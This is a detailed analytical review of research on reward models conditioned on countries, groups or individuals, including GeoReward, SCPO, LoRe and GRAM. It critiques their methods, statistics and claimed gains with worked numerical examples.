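The third component, the selective sensitivity loss, adds a penalty to the standard loss whenever the model gets a pair wrong. The size of the penalty depends on the final-layer hidden states at three tokens: one for the country, one for the product and one for the image. Liu and colleagues define the model's focus on the country as

$$F_c = \frac{\|H_c\|}{\sum_j \|H_j\|},$$

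which is the length (or norm) of the country token's vector as a share of the total length over all tokens. They define $F_p$ and $F_i$ in the same way for the product and the image. Each error then costs an extra

$$0.1 \times \big[(1-F_c) + (1-F_p) + (1-F_i)\big].$$

The researchers designed this loss to stop the model from giving too little weight to the country, but the formula doesn't treat the country differently from the other inputs. Lengthening the image's vector lowers the penalty just as well, even though the image is one of the inputs that supposedly outweigh the country.

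The length of a vector also doesn't measure attention, though Liu and colleagues present it that way in their slides. Attention weights control how much information the model draws from each token when it computes the other tokens' vectors. The final-layer vectors come after all the attention steps, and the prediction head reads only the last token's vector. GeoReward could therefore double the length of the country token's final vector without changing any prediction. The penalty can affect predictions only indirectly, through the weights that all tokens share.

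By our estimate, the extra loss should have almost no effect on training. In an input of 500 tokens with vectors of equal length, each focus is 0.002 and an error adds 0.2994 to the loss. Doubling the length of the country's vector lowers this to 0.2992. For comparison, the standard loss is 0.69 when the model gives both images a 50% chance. The constant part of the penalty, about 0.3 per error, doesn't guide training either, because an answer is either right or wrong, which provides no gradient.

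When the researchers added only this loss to the model with a head, they reported that accuracy rose 0.44 points to 56.04%. But the ten country accuracies in the same row average 55.60%, the same as the score without the loss.

Liu and colleagues also derive GeoReward's general design from a Bayesian model in an appendix. The derived loss differs from the one GeoReward uses. It has two terms that keep the model's internal estimates close to prior distributions and no term for the length of hidden states. The derived gate depends on both the images and the country and stays between 0 and 1, whereas the actual adapter depends only on the country and has no such limits. So the derivation supports, at most, the broad idea of interpreting the images in light of the country.

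### What each component adds

The researchers trained a version of the model with each combination of components:

| Added to the model with a head | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.60% | – |
| Adapter | 55.92% | 0.32 |
| Retrieval | 56.01% | 0.41 |
| Loss | 56.04% | 0.44 |
| Adapter and loss | 56.81% | 1.21 |
| Adapter and retrieval | 56.95% | 1.35 |
| Retrieval and loss | 57.98% | 2.38 |
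| All three | 60.37% | 4.77 |

The gains from the three components used separately add up to 1.17 points, so about three quarters of the total gain appears only when they are combined. Liu and colleagues call this synergy. In their account, retrieval supplies knowledge about the market, the adapter uses it to adjust the visual features, and the loss keeps the model's attention on the country.

The formulas don't support this account. The adapter's only input is the country's name, and the retrieved suggestion enters after the network's last layer, so the adapter has no access to it. The loss's effect is even harder to explain. Removing the loss from the full model lowers the score by 3.42 points, although it should barely affect training and seems to do nothing by itself. The code may differ from the formulas, in which case the formulas explain little about why GeoReward works.

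Chance differences between training runs are another possible explanation. Training the same network with different random seeds usually gives somewhat different results, and Liu and colleagues report one result per version, with no sign of repeat runs. Their 95% margin of 0.23 points covers only the chance variation in which pairs ended up in the test set.

The margin is probably too narrow even for that purpose. The test set seems to contain the same products in all ten countries, and a model that judges a pair correctly for France will often be right for Spain too. The 180,550 pairs therefore carry less information than as many independent pairs would. If a model that was right about a product in one country were right about it in all ten, and likewise when it was wrong, the margin would be 0.73 points, the same as for a single country.

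Even so, the full GeoReward model's lead is large enough that it probably does beat the model with a head on this test set. The researchers resampled each country's test pairs 10,000 times, and GeoReward's advantage was statistically significant in every country ($p < 0.001$). The gains of 0.3 to 0.4 points from single components are too small to interpret without repeat runs.

### Simpler alternatives

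Liu and colleagues also compared GeoReward with other losses and much simpler models:

| Method | Accuracy | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.28% | 51.17% (Spain) | 54.35% (Australia) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 55.39% | 54.87% (Brazil) | 56.07% (Japan) |
| Classification head | 55.60% | 50.86% (Spain) | 59.21% (Saudi Arabia) |
| Head with re-weighted loss | 55.87% | 51.37% (United States) | 59.61% (Spain) |
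| Head with focal loss | 58.10% | 54.97% (Spain) | 61.88% (Japan) |
| GeoReward | 60.37% | 56.33% (Spain) | 63.54% (Japan) |

The overall accuracies have margins of 0.22 or 0.23 points, with the same limitations as above.

Focal loss is the strongest alternative. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the ordinary loss for a pair is $-\log p$. Focal loss multiplies this by $(1-p)^k$, with no term for the country. With a typical $k$ of 2, a pair at $p = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its ordinary loss and one at $p = 0.5$ keeps 25%, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model hasn't yet got right.

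Focal loss alone raised accuracy by 2.5 points, more than half of GeoReward's gain. It also slightly outscored every pair of GeoReward's components. Its advantage may be larger, since the ten country accuracies for focal loss average 58.49%.

Saudi Arabia accounts for at least a third of the remaining gap between focal loss and GeoReward. Focal loss scored 55.24% there and GeoReward 62.93%. Across the other nine markets, focal loss averaged 58.9% and GeoReward 60.1%, and focal loss was slightly ahead in Korea. It isn't clear why focal loss does so badly in Saudi Arabia, where the ordinary head does best.

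Liu and colleagues argue that focal loss fails to make predictions consistent across countries, citing its sensitivity of 12.02%, compared with 40.84% for GeoReward. But with ten countries, sensitivity at this accuracy can't be lower than about 31%, so the 12.02% figure isn't valid evidence against focal loss. They also don't report results for focal loss combined with the adapter or retrieval, so it's unclear whether those components would improve a better-trained baseline.

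Focal loss may have helped partly because it does little to increase the model's confidence on training pairs it already gets right. The researchers trained for three passes over noisy click data, so overfitting is a real possibility. If focal loss helped by limiting overfitting, a shorter training run with the ordinary loss might recover some of the same gain.

The re-weighted loss singles out the country by weighting each training example according to how important the country's token is, as measured by gradients, but it gained only 0.27 points. Its country figures look odd, and the columns may be out of order. It scored 59.61% in Spain, 3.3 points above GeoReward and nearly 9 above the ordinary head, but only 51.37% in the United States.

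Logistic regression shows how well a single set of image preferences works across all countries. It uses the same kinds of input as the decision trees, but the title, country and category are the same for both images, so in a linear model they can only shift the prediction towards A or B regardless of what the images show. Only the difference between the embeddings compares the images, and its weights are the same for every market. The decision trees can combine the country with the image difference, and they scored 3.1 points higher. Some of that gain could come from other combinations, such as category with image difference, because tastes in watches and shoes may differ.

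### Does GeoReward learn what sets each market apart?

GeoReward beat the ordinary head in every market, by between 3.7 points (Saudi Arabia) and 5.5 points (Spain). If it had mainly learned local tastes, we might expect large gains in markets with unusual tastes and small ones elsewhere. Gains this even fit better with a model that became somewhat better at predicting clicks in general. The sensitivity results also fit this explanation, because sensitivity rose about as much as the rise in accuracy alone would predict.

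Liu and colleagues say that GeoReward is more balanced across countries than the head, but the variances they report, 7.12 for the head and 8.18 for GeoReward, imply the opposite. The country accuracies in their table support the claim, with a variance of about 7.4 for the head and 5.7 for GeoReward (standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.4 points). The 8.18 seems to be the head's variance, calculated by dividing by nine instead of ten.

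To test GeoReward on a market with less data, the researchers also cut Chile's training pairs from about 82,000 to about 24,600 (30%) and left the other nine markets unchanged. Accuracy on Chile fell from 61.12% to 52.84%. Random guessing gives 50%, so GeoReward lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The researchers describe the result as keeping over 85% of the original accuracy, but guessing would keep 82%.

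A drop this large is surprising, because the cut removed only 7% of the training data. When the researchers hid the country's name from the fully trained GeoReward, its accuracy on Chile fell by just 1.8 or 2.9 points (the paper's two tables disagree). So most of the model's accuracy on Chilean clicks didn't depend on the country's name, and much of it should have carried over from the other nine markets.

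Retrieval may partly explain the poor result, since it uses only records from the same country and had far fewer to choose from after the cut. But GeoReward without retrieval scored 57.05% on Chile, well above 52.84%. Liu and colleagues don't report how the ordinary head scores after the same cut, so the test can't show whether the components make a reward model more or less dependent on local data.

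### Other reward models that take the group as an input

As of October 2026, nobody outside Alibaba appears to have replicated GeoReward. The closest outside evidence comes from JD.com, another large Chinese online retailer, which has its own reward models for advertising clicks.

*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a JD.com model that predicts which of two images will get more clicks across all users. Four general chatbot models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored around 50% on this task without further training. These chatbots are old and aren't reward models, but the result suggests that broad training doesn't automatically teach a model what people click on.

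The same study found a notable gain from using a classification head instead of written answers. This makes it more plausible that some of the head's 11-point gain on Alibaba's data is real, even if a scoring error inflated it. Adding click rates to the training objective improved accuracy further. GeoReward's labels record only which image won, so a pair with click rates of 2.0% and 1.0% counts the same as one with 2.0% and 1.8%. Training on the size of the gap would be another way to change the loss, and would use information GeoReward discards.

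In *One Size, Many Fits* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues describe a later JD.com system that also gives the reward model information about the group of users viewing the images. They first train a model to predict clicks from a user's attributes, the product and the image. For each product, they then use the features this model learned to cluster the people who viewed it. The clusters can therefore follow gender for smartphones and age for shoes, if those traits predict clicks. A small network encodes the centre of a cluster and several points further out as a single token. The reward model takes this token and both images as input, and a classification head predicts which image got more clicks from that group.

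A single token among many represents the group, and Liu and colleagues blame the same arrangement for their model's failure. But this token carries more information than a country's name. It already summarises what is known about the cluster's members, whereas the word "Korea" is only a label until training connects it with clicks. The token could therefore also help with groups that are new to the model. Lu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for the whole system on a dataset of about 600,000 groups formed from nearly 40 million users. Those results also reflect the grouping method and the image generator, so they don't show how much the token contributes.

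Other researchers condition reward models on a single person's preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports about 70% accuracy for new users after ten examples from each. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses one model to explain a user's past choices between images in ordinary language. A second model uses this explanation to identify the qualities that matter to the user and judge a new pair of images on them. The paper's 2026 model card lists the base model as Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, which is from the same family as GeoReward's. In principle, the same method could replace the word "Korea" with a paragraph about which advertising images Korean shoppers have clicked on.

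*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) represents each user as a vector. For a new user, the system uses their ratings of 15 images to blend the vectors of five training users. This model predicted both individual and population-wide ratings better than HPSv3, a strong general-purpose scorer, on every measure. But the researchers used HPSv3 and the other scorers without further training, while their own model had trained on the same kind of ratings as the test. Its better population-wide results suggest that some of the advantage came from this training data rather than from knowing the user.

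## Can a general reward model help select and weight the niche data?

GeoReward adds components to the model, but a developer can instead leave the model as it is and change which preference pairs it learns from. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) uses a general reward model to sort a country's preference pairs before fine-tuning on them. This method, SCPO, beat plain fine-tuning by 1.3 points on average with an older starting model but did about a point worse with a newer one.

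### How SCPO filters and weights pairs

Suppose that an annotator in Chile preferred answer $y_+$ to answer $y_-$. A general reward model scores both, and the score gap is $\Delta = r_{\text{general}}(y_+) - r_{\text{general}}(y_-)$. SCPO keeps the pair for training only if the general model gives the annotator's choice a probability below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sigma(\Delta) < \tau.$$

At the default threshold of 0.5, this drops every pair on which the general model agrees with the annotator. SCPO then multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss of each remaining pair by a weight:

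$$W = \min\left(e^{\Delta/\beta},\ 1\right).$$

The temperature $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. At a temperature of 1, a pair with a gap of −1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a gap of −3 gets 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an annotator's mistake or an extreme view. Focal loss, which did well on the advertising data, instead gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets most wrong.

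At the start of training, the model is still identical to the general one, so we can calculate the effect of the weights. In the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to a pair's score gap has magnitude $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.95 for a gap of −3 and 0.05 for a gap of +3. At a temperature of 1, the weights for these pairs are 0.05 and 0.95, so both weighted gradients are about 0.05, and a disagreement has exactly as much influence as an agreement of the same size. If a developer applies the weights without the filter, the agreements have more total influence because there are more of them, and the model mostly becomes more confident in what it already predicted.

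A tuned version of SCPO uses a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 1.1. It keeps 58% of the training pairs, compared with 41% at the default threshold. In the extra pairs, the general model scores the annotator's choice only slightly higher than the alternative, and all of these pairs get full weight. Tuned SCPO therefore concentrates on pairs whose two responses get similar scores from the general model, whichever one the annotator chose.

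### Results in seven countries

The pairs come from PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Each participant held several conversations with chatbots, some about values or controversial topics. Up to four chatbots answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated chatbot, which gave two answers at each turn.

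Oh and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They left out countries with too few participants, as well as Britain and the United States, whose preferences they treat as the majority's. They trained a separate model for each country on pairs from 85% of its participants and tested it on pairs from the rest. Each model started from either a small, older reward model from the OpenAssistant project or the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reward model. The starting model also served as the general model that sorted the pairs. They ran each setting three times.

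| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55% | 62.55% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.12% | 62.86% |
| Filtering alone | 46.87% | 39.11% |
| Weighting alone | 61.13% | 63.01% |
| SCPO, default settings | 62.72% | 61.36% |
| SCPO, tuned | 63.42% | 61.79% |

These figures average pairwise accuracy across the seven countries. With OpenAssistant, tuned SCPO gains 4.9 points over the unadapted model, but plain fine-tuning already gains 3.6. With Tülu 3, the best method is weighting alone, which gains less than half a point, and both versions of full SCPO score below the unadapted model.

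The unadapted Tülu 3 model also scores slightly higher than the OpenAssistant model with plain fine-tuning on a country's own data. On this test, switching to a better general model improved scores about as much as collecting local preferences and training on them.

According to the paper's abstract, SCPO is up to 280% more data-efficient than training on everything. This figure seems to refer to Tülu 3, where the filter keeps about a third of the pairs and the filtered versions lost accuracy. The filter also reduces only the data used in training. It has to compare the general model's choice with the annotator's, so a developer must still pay people to label every pair before discarding most of them.

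### The advertised seven points

The abstract also reports gains of up to 7 points over the baseline. On PRISM, that figure comes from Mexico, where plain fine-tuning scored 60.93% and SCPO with default settings scored 67.65%. The tuned version, which has the best overall average, scored 63.39% there, a gain of 2.5 points.

The error bars understate the uncertainty in the larger gain, 6.7 points on Mexico. The bars for the three Mexican results are between 1.3 and 1.8 points, but they measure only how much the results change when the researchers shuffle the training data differently. They don't include the variation from the choice of test pairs. Mexico's test set appears to have only 122 pairs, because the accuracies of single runs all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 122. With 122 pairs, the 95% margin on one accuracy is more than 8 points either way, and the 6.7-point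 gain comes to about eight pairs.

Those pairs also come from very few people. PRISM has about 18 rated turns per participant, so 122 pairs would come from roughly seven Mexicans, or fewer if the researchers made several pairs from each opening turn. A model that happened to match one participant's preferences could do well on the whole test.

By the same calculation, the other countries have between 281 and 462 test pairs each, which brings the total to about 2,265. The published averages weight each country equally, so a Mexican pair counts almost four times as much as a Chilean one. If every pair counts equally, default SCPO's lead over plain fine-tuning shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.1, and tuned SCPO's lead shrinks from 1.3 to 1.0, or about 23 pairs. If tuned SCPO and the plain fine-tuned model give different answers on 15% of the test pairs, chance alone would typically produce a difference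 of about 18 pairs.

Oh and colleagues also seem to have chosen the threshold and temperature that scored best on the test set, which tends to inflate the tuned result's accuracy. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing these settings. They tried nine thresholds and eleven temperatures, and the accuracies they list for these trials fit the same test-set sizes as the main results.

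These trials also suggest that the error bars understate even the variation between training runs. One trial used the default threshold and temperature but averaged 60.98%, compared with 62.72% in the main results. In Israel it scored 59.15%, while the main result is 64.32% with an error bar of half a point. A different learning rate might explain this, but the gap between two runs with the same filter and weights is still larger than SCPO's average advantage over plain fine-tuning.

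### Is it the selection that helps?

SCPO might work only because it trains on less data, which can reduce overfitting. To test this, the researchers replaced SCPO's filter with a random choice of the same number of pairs and kept the weights. With OpenAssistant, random filtering averaged 60.26% and SCPO's filter 63.73%. SCPO's filter scored higher in every one of the seven countries except South Africa.

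This 3.5-point difference is the best evidence for the method, since it is harder to put down to chance. It shows that the general model's scores are useful for choosing which pairs to keep when the weights are used. But plain fine-tuning, with neither filter nor weights, also beat the random control, scoring 62.12%. The weights alone lowered the score by about a point. Part of the filter's benefit comes from reversing that drop, because it removes the confident agreements that would otherwise dominate the weighted loss.

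### What accuracy on the disputed pairs means

Oh and colleagues also report accuracy on the "true country-specific" subset, the test pairs on which a country's annotators disagree with the general model. For OpenAssistant, this subset is about 41% of all test pairs.

The unadapted model scores zero on this subset by construction, because the subset consists of its own errors. A model that always contradicted it would score 100%. The figure therefore needs a companion, which is how often a trained model reverses the choices that the general model had got right. We can calculate this from the published accuracies and the sizes of the test sets:

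| Training (OpenAssistant) | General model's errors corrected | General model's right choices reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.37% | about 14% |
| Filtering alone | 63.01% | about 64% |
| Weighting alone | 18.21% | about 9% |
| Opposite weighting | 46.70% | about 36% |
| SCPO, default settings | 40.57% | about 22% |
| SCPO, tuned | 28.69% | about 12% |

With filtering alone, the model scores 63.01% in the middle column, but it reverses the general model's right and wrong choices at the same rate. It was trained only on pairs the general model got wrong, so it learned to contradict that model but almost nothing about when to do so. The score is therefore no evidence that it captures any country's preferences better.

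Opposite weighting, which gives larger disagreements more weight, has a milder form of the same problem. Tuned SCPO is better than plain fine-tuning by only one or two points in each column.

Weighting alone corrects a third fewer errors than plain fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues see this as a benefit because they think a very high score on the subset may indicate a model skewed towards extreme opinions. The lower correction rate could equally mean that weighting has removed the cultural differences the model was supposed to learn.

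### Noise or culture?

The niche data certainly contains noise to remove. One of the paper's examples is a Chilean pair whose two answers the participant rated 94 and 93. SCPO gives this pair half weight, but such a small difference on a slider with hidden numbers may mean nothing. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds measurement noise, and treated ratings within five points of each other as ties when they ranked chatbots. They also note that the two answers in later turns are more alike because they come from the same chatbot.

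Labelling mistakes are also more common among pairs where the general model disagrees with the label. Suppose 20% of labels are mistaken and the general model predicts people's real preferences correctly 70% of the time. It will then disagree with 38% of the labels, and 37% of those disagreements will be labelling mistakes. Among pairs where the model is confident and right 90% of the time, mistakes account for 69% of the disagreements. This is a good reason to trust labels less when the model strongly disagrees with them, but it assumes that the model's confidence is a guide to what this country prefers, which is in doubt.

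Now suppose that 80% of a country's annotators prefer A to B and the general model gives B a probability of 95%. Each label for A gets a weight of about 0.05, while each label for B keeps its full weight. Labels for A then make up only 17% of the total weight, so a model trained this way would choose B. Plain fine-tuning on the same labels would have taught it to choose A.

Filtering has the opposite problem. It removes all the labels for B, because the general model already scores B higher, and leaves only labels for A. That happens to be correct here, but the filter would do the same if only 20% of the country preferred A. Neither step measures how consistently the country's people choose, which distinguishes a shared preference from a labeling mistake or one person's opinion.

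A disagreement can also come from an error in the general model. In one pair from Canada, a participant said they were old and asked how to start learning Japanese. One answer began to address the question. The other continued the user's message, beginning "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The participant preferred the first, but the general model scored the second 6.25 points higher. The disagreement has nothing to do with Canadian culture, and the participant's label is surely right. SCPO keeps the pair but gives it a weight of 0.002, so this useful correction has almost no effect on training.

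PRISM can't show how common each case is, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person rated each answer. Kirk and colleagues did find groups of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", and people still differed in which answers they liked. Some of that variation is individual. When Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, chance differences made the ten best chatbots hard to rank. The seven SCPO test sets contain far fewer people.

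Oh and colleagues say that their subset is a measurement convenience that doesn't capture authentic cultural values, and that results on English conversations may not carry over to Spanish in Chile or Hebrew in Israel. They don't report how a model trained on one country's pairs performs on another's test pairs. If a model trained on Canadian pairs predicted Chilean choices as well as the Chilean model does, the gain from fine-tuning would reflect PRISM's short answers and contentious topics rather than preferences specific to Chile.

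### A second test, on survey answers

Oh and colleagues also tested SCPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled it for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The dataset includes the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. Oh and colleagues had the reward model score every option and compared the scores with those shares. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, so identical distributions score 100%.

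| Country | General model | Group Preference Optimization | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.04% | 83.16% | 92.57% |
| Australia | 82.10% | 82.78% | 81.76% |
| Mexico | 83.97% | 83.42% | 92.53% |
| Canada | 82.85% | 83.73% | 91.87% |
| Average | 82.99% | 83.27% | 89.68% |

The average gain of 6.7 points on the survey test is much larger than any gain on PRISM, but the researchers tested only countries where a version of SCPO had already won on PRISM. They left out New Zealand and Israel because plain fine-tuning had done better there, and South Africa for lack of data. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, has the same survey figures but no tuned results. In the current version, tuned SCPO beats plain fine-tuning in Israel, but Israel is still missing from the survey test.

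The comparison also lacks a row for plain fine-tuning, so the whole gain in Chile, Mexico and Canada could come from training on PRISM rather than from the filter or the weights.

The similarity measure can give a cautious prediction a high score even when it ranks the options wrongly. Suppose that 60% of a country chooses "approve" and 40% "disapprove". A model that predicts 95% and 5% ranks the options correctly but gets a similarity of only 63% (with base-2 logarithms), while one that predicts 45% and 55% ranks them wrongly and gets 87%. If fine-tuning brought the model's scores for the options closer together, similarity could rise without the model ranking them any better. Pairwise accuracy on the same questions would show whether this happened.

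Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys weren't designed to test language models, and that a national average hides how much people within a country disagree. An option such as "Agree strongly" is also a strange thing for a reward model to score, since nobody wants it as a chatbot's answer.

### Learning from other groups

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), the competing method in the survey test, adds a small transformer to a frozen language model and trains it on many groups in turn. The transformer is given some of one group's answers and predicts the rest, and training maximises the average log-probability of the held-back answers over all the training groups. It can then adapt to a new group from a few examples given as input, with no further training. With 15 or 20 example questions per group, it beat the next-best method by 8.4% on average across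 countries in GlobalOpinionQA. A separate reward model trained on the same few examples did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, probably because it overfitted. Giving the transformer a description of the group as well as the examples lowered its score slightly. Because training optimises the average over the training groups, it doesn't guarantee good predictions for a new group whose opinions follow a different pattern from all of theirs.

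Group-robust training protects whichever group the model currently serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, name the group in the prompt and minimise the largest of the groups' losses:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ L(\pi, D_g).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, which they train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the GRPO algorithm behind Think-as-Locals.) During training, each group's weight grows with its accumulated loss, so groups the model fits badly count for more. In a test with Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, this raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the method can lower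 average performance and that it helps little when groups are similar in size and difficulty. It treats high loss as a sign that a group needs more weight, which is the opposite of SCPO's approach. If a country's loss is high because its labels are noisy, group-robust training will keep raising the weight of labels that no model can predict.

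## How much niche data is needed, and how much of the model must change?

SCPO trains on fewer pairs, but people still have to label all of them. A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by adjusting fewer of the model's weights, but the model can then express fewer differences between groups.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight of a reward model, about 8 billion in many open ones. A low-rank adapter adjusts perhaps tens of millions. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and learn a few dozen numbers that represent how much a group values each of several shared qualities. Or they can skip training and put examples of the group's choices in a generative judge's prompt.

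### A few weights over shared features

A reward-feature model gives each output several scores instead of one, and each group combines them with its own weights. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of feature scores for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_g$ is the list of weights for group $g$, the reward is

$$r_g(x,y) = w_g \cdot \phi(x,y).$$

Suppose the features are detail and politeness, and answer A scores 2 and 1 while answer B scores 0.5 and 2. A group with weights of 1 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 2.2 and B a reward of 0.9, so it picks A 79% of the time. A group with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1.75, so it picks A 15% of the time.

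The developer first learns the features from the choices of many people, using data that records who made each choice. For a new person or group, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. This step is ordinary logistic regression, which works with few examples when there are few weights. Training finds whichever features best explain how people's choices differ, so the features don't come with names like "politeness".

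Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, applied this idea to a frozen general-purpose reward model that turns each answer into 4,096 numbers. They learned a linear map from those numbers to a few features, then tested the result on people whose choices had played no part in training:

| Dataset | Choices from each new person | Original reward model | One model retrained for everyone | LoRe |
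|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 9 | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 57.3% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least informative because each simulated user is a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. On the Reddit summaries, which 40 real annotators compared, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when its features were learned from 150 choices per training annotator instead of 100.

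The PRISM result is surprising because four two-way choices give at most four bits of information about a person, enough to place them roughly among a few types. The result is an average over 20 random splits of the participants, so a lucky split can't explain it. Another method, PAL, almost matched LoRe on people in the training data (70.8% against 71.0%) but reached only 59.0% on new people.

The gain is also much larger than plain fine-tuning or SCPO achieved on PRISM with whole countries' data, although the test pairs and starting models differ. One possible reason is that PRISM's participants differ more from person to person than from country to country. Bose and colleagues fitted weights only to individuals, so their experiment can't confirm this.

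LoRe can fail for groups with unusual preferences because it requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which makes the reward a weighted average of the features. If every feature favours answer A, LoRe will predict A for everyone. More labels from a culture that prefers B won't help unless the developer also retrains the features.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* allows negative weights. The researchers tested their model mainly on simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties, such as an answer's length or number of adverbs. The roughly 70% accuracy reported earlier, after ten choices per new user, comes from this test. In a test closer to real groups, they used existing reward models as the "users". They held out one of these at a time and adapted their own model to it with 50 examples. Their model matched or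 beat an ordinary reward model in most cases.

They also refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model to a new user's ten choices, which gave no improvement. They conclude that features learned without knowing who chose what can't capture how people differ. LoRe's results suggest another explanation, since its features are combinations of an ordinary reward model's outputs. The layer they refitted has about two thousand weights, far too many to set with ten choices. LoRe uses earlier users' choices to narrow these down to a few useful combinations.

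### More people or more labels per person?

The same study derives a bound on how far a model's average loss on new people can differ from its loss in training. With $m$ people who each label $n$ pairs, the main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across one person's choices and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Suppose both equal 1 and the budget is 1,000 labels. Ten people with 100 labels each give 0.32, while 1,000 people with one label each give 0.04. Extra labels from the same ten people could never bring the figure below 0.32 by more than a hair, because $V_{\text{between}}$ remains.

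The bound suggests that a developer collecting a country's preferences should recruit many people rather than ask a few for hundreds of judgments, though it doesn't mean that a model can learn someone's weights from a single label. In PRISM, a country may have only a few dozen participants, and a model can fit their quirks very well without learning much about the country.

### When a few thousand pairs are enough

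In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) designed a generative reward model to need few labels for a new task. They first trained a language model on 400,000 prompts, each with two answers but no preference label, so that it learned to write both answers. They then used general preference data to teach it to choose between answers.

GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on 3,000 human comparisons between summaries. A reward model trained on the full set of 92,000 reached 77.8%, so GRAM came within 2.2 points using about 3% of the labels.

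GRAM had probably trained on summaries before the 3,000 pairs, because its general data included some. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the unlabelled data but always fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled summary pairs. Accuracy was 74.7% when all the unlabelled answers were summaries, 71.6% with a general mix, and 67.4% when they removed summaries from the mix. Without any training on unlabelled data, it was 56.5%.

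Unlabelled material from the target domain can thus replace some labels. For a cultural reward model, this might mean collecting many answers about Korean weddings before asking Koreans to compare any. But the model could learn only the subject matter from those answers, not which ones Koreans prefer.

Summarisation is also an easy target because its annotators mostly agree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, examined the five most active annotators in a Reddit summary dataset and found that each matched the majority vote on 81% to 87% of pairs. These figures are somewhat inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five judged every pair at random, each would still match the majority 69% of the time. Still, a model that learns what makes a good summary in general will do well for all five.

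In a dataset with eight simulated users, the same measure ranged from 33% to 93%. For the user at 33%, a perfect model of the majority would be wrong on two-thirds of pairs, and fine-tuning would have to reverse much of what the model had learned. GRAM's curve is of little help in estimating how many labels that would take. In GeoReward's reduced-data test, accuracy was only 53% after training on about 24,600 Chilean pairs, though this may be partly due to noise in the clicks.

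### A separate model for each person

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the Reddit summaries and two simulated datasets, using the now-dated LLaMA-2-7B as the base for their reward models. The best method trained one model for everyone, with a learned vector for each user. Its loss combined two predictions for every choice, one with the user's vector and one without, so that the model could learn what users had in common. Fine-tuning a separate reward model for each person came second overall, and the best method beat it by up to 6%. On the summaries, almost all methods did about equally well, as one would expect when people agree.

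The separate models were trained on thousands of comparisons per person, which a small group may not be able to supply. The researchers therefore also tested new simulated users with only 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. Group Preference Optimization, which learns from many groups how to adapt to a new one, came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on the full data. Fine-tuning the shared model on the same few comparisons did clearly worse. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the shared model unchanged.

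In the other simulated dataset, users had directly opposed preferences about expertise, detail and style. Group Preference Optimization and a reward model given the user's ID at the start of the prompt both did poorly on it, and more training data helped neither. This supports the idea behind GeoReward that a short label in the prompt can condition a model too weakly, although GeoReward's own evidence for this is poor.

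The method with the best average accuracy was not the best for every user. For the simulated user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, the shared model failed, the separate model worked, and the model with user vectors only partly succeeded. A developer who wants to serve a dissenting group should therefore check each method's accuracy for that group before choosing one by its average.

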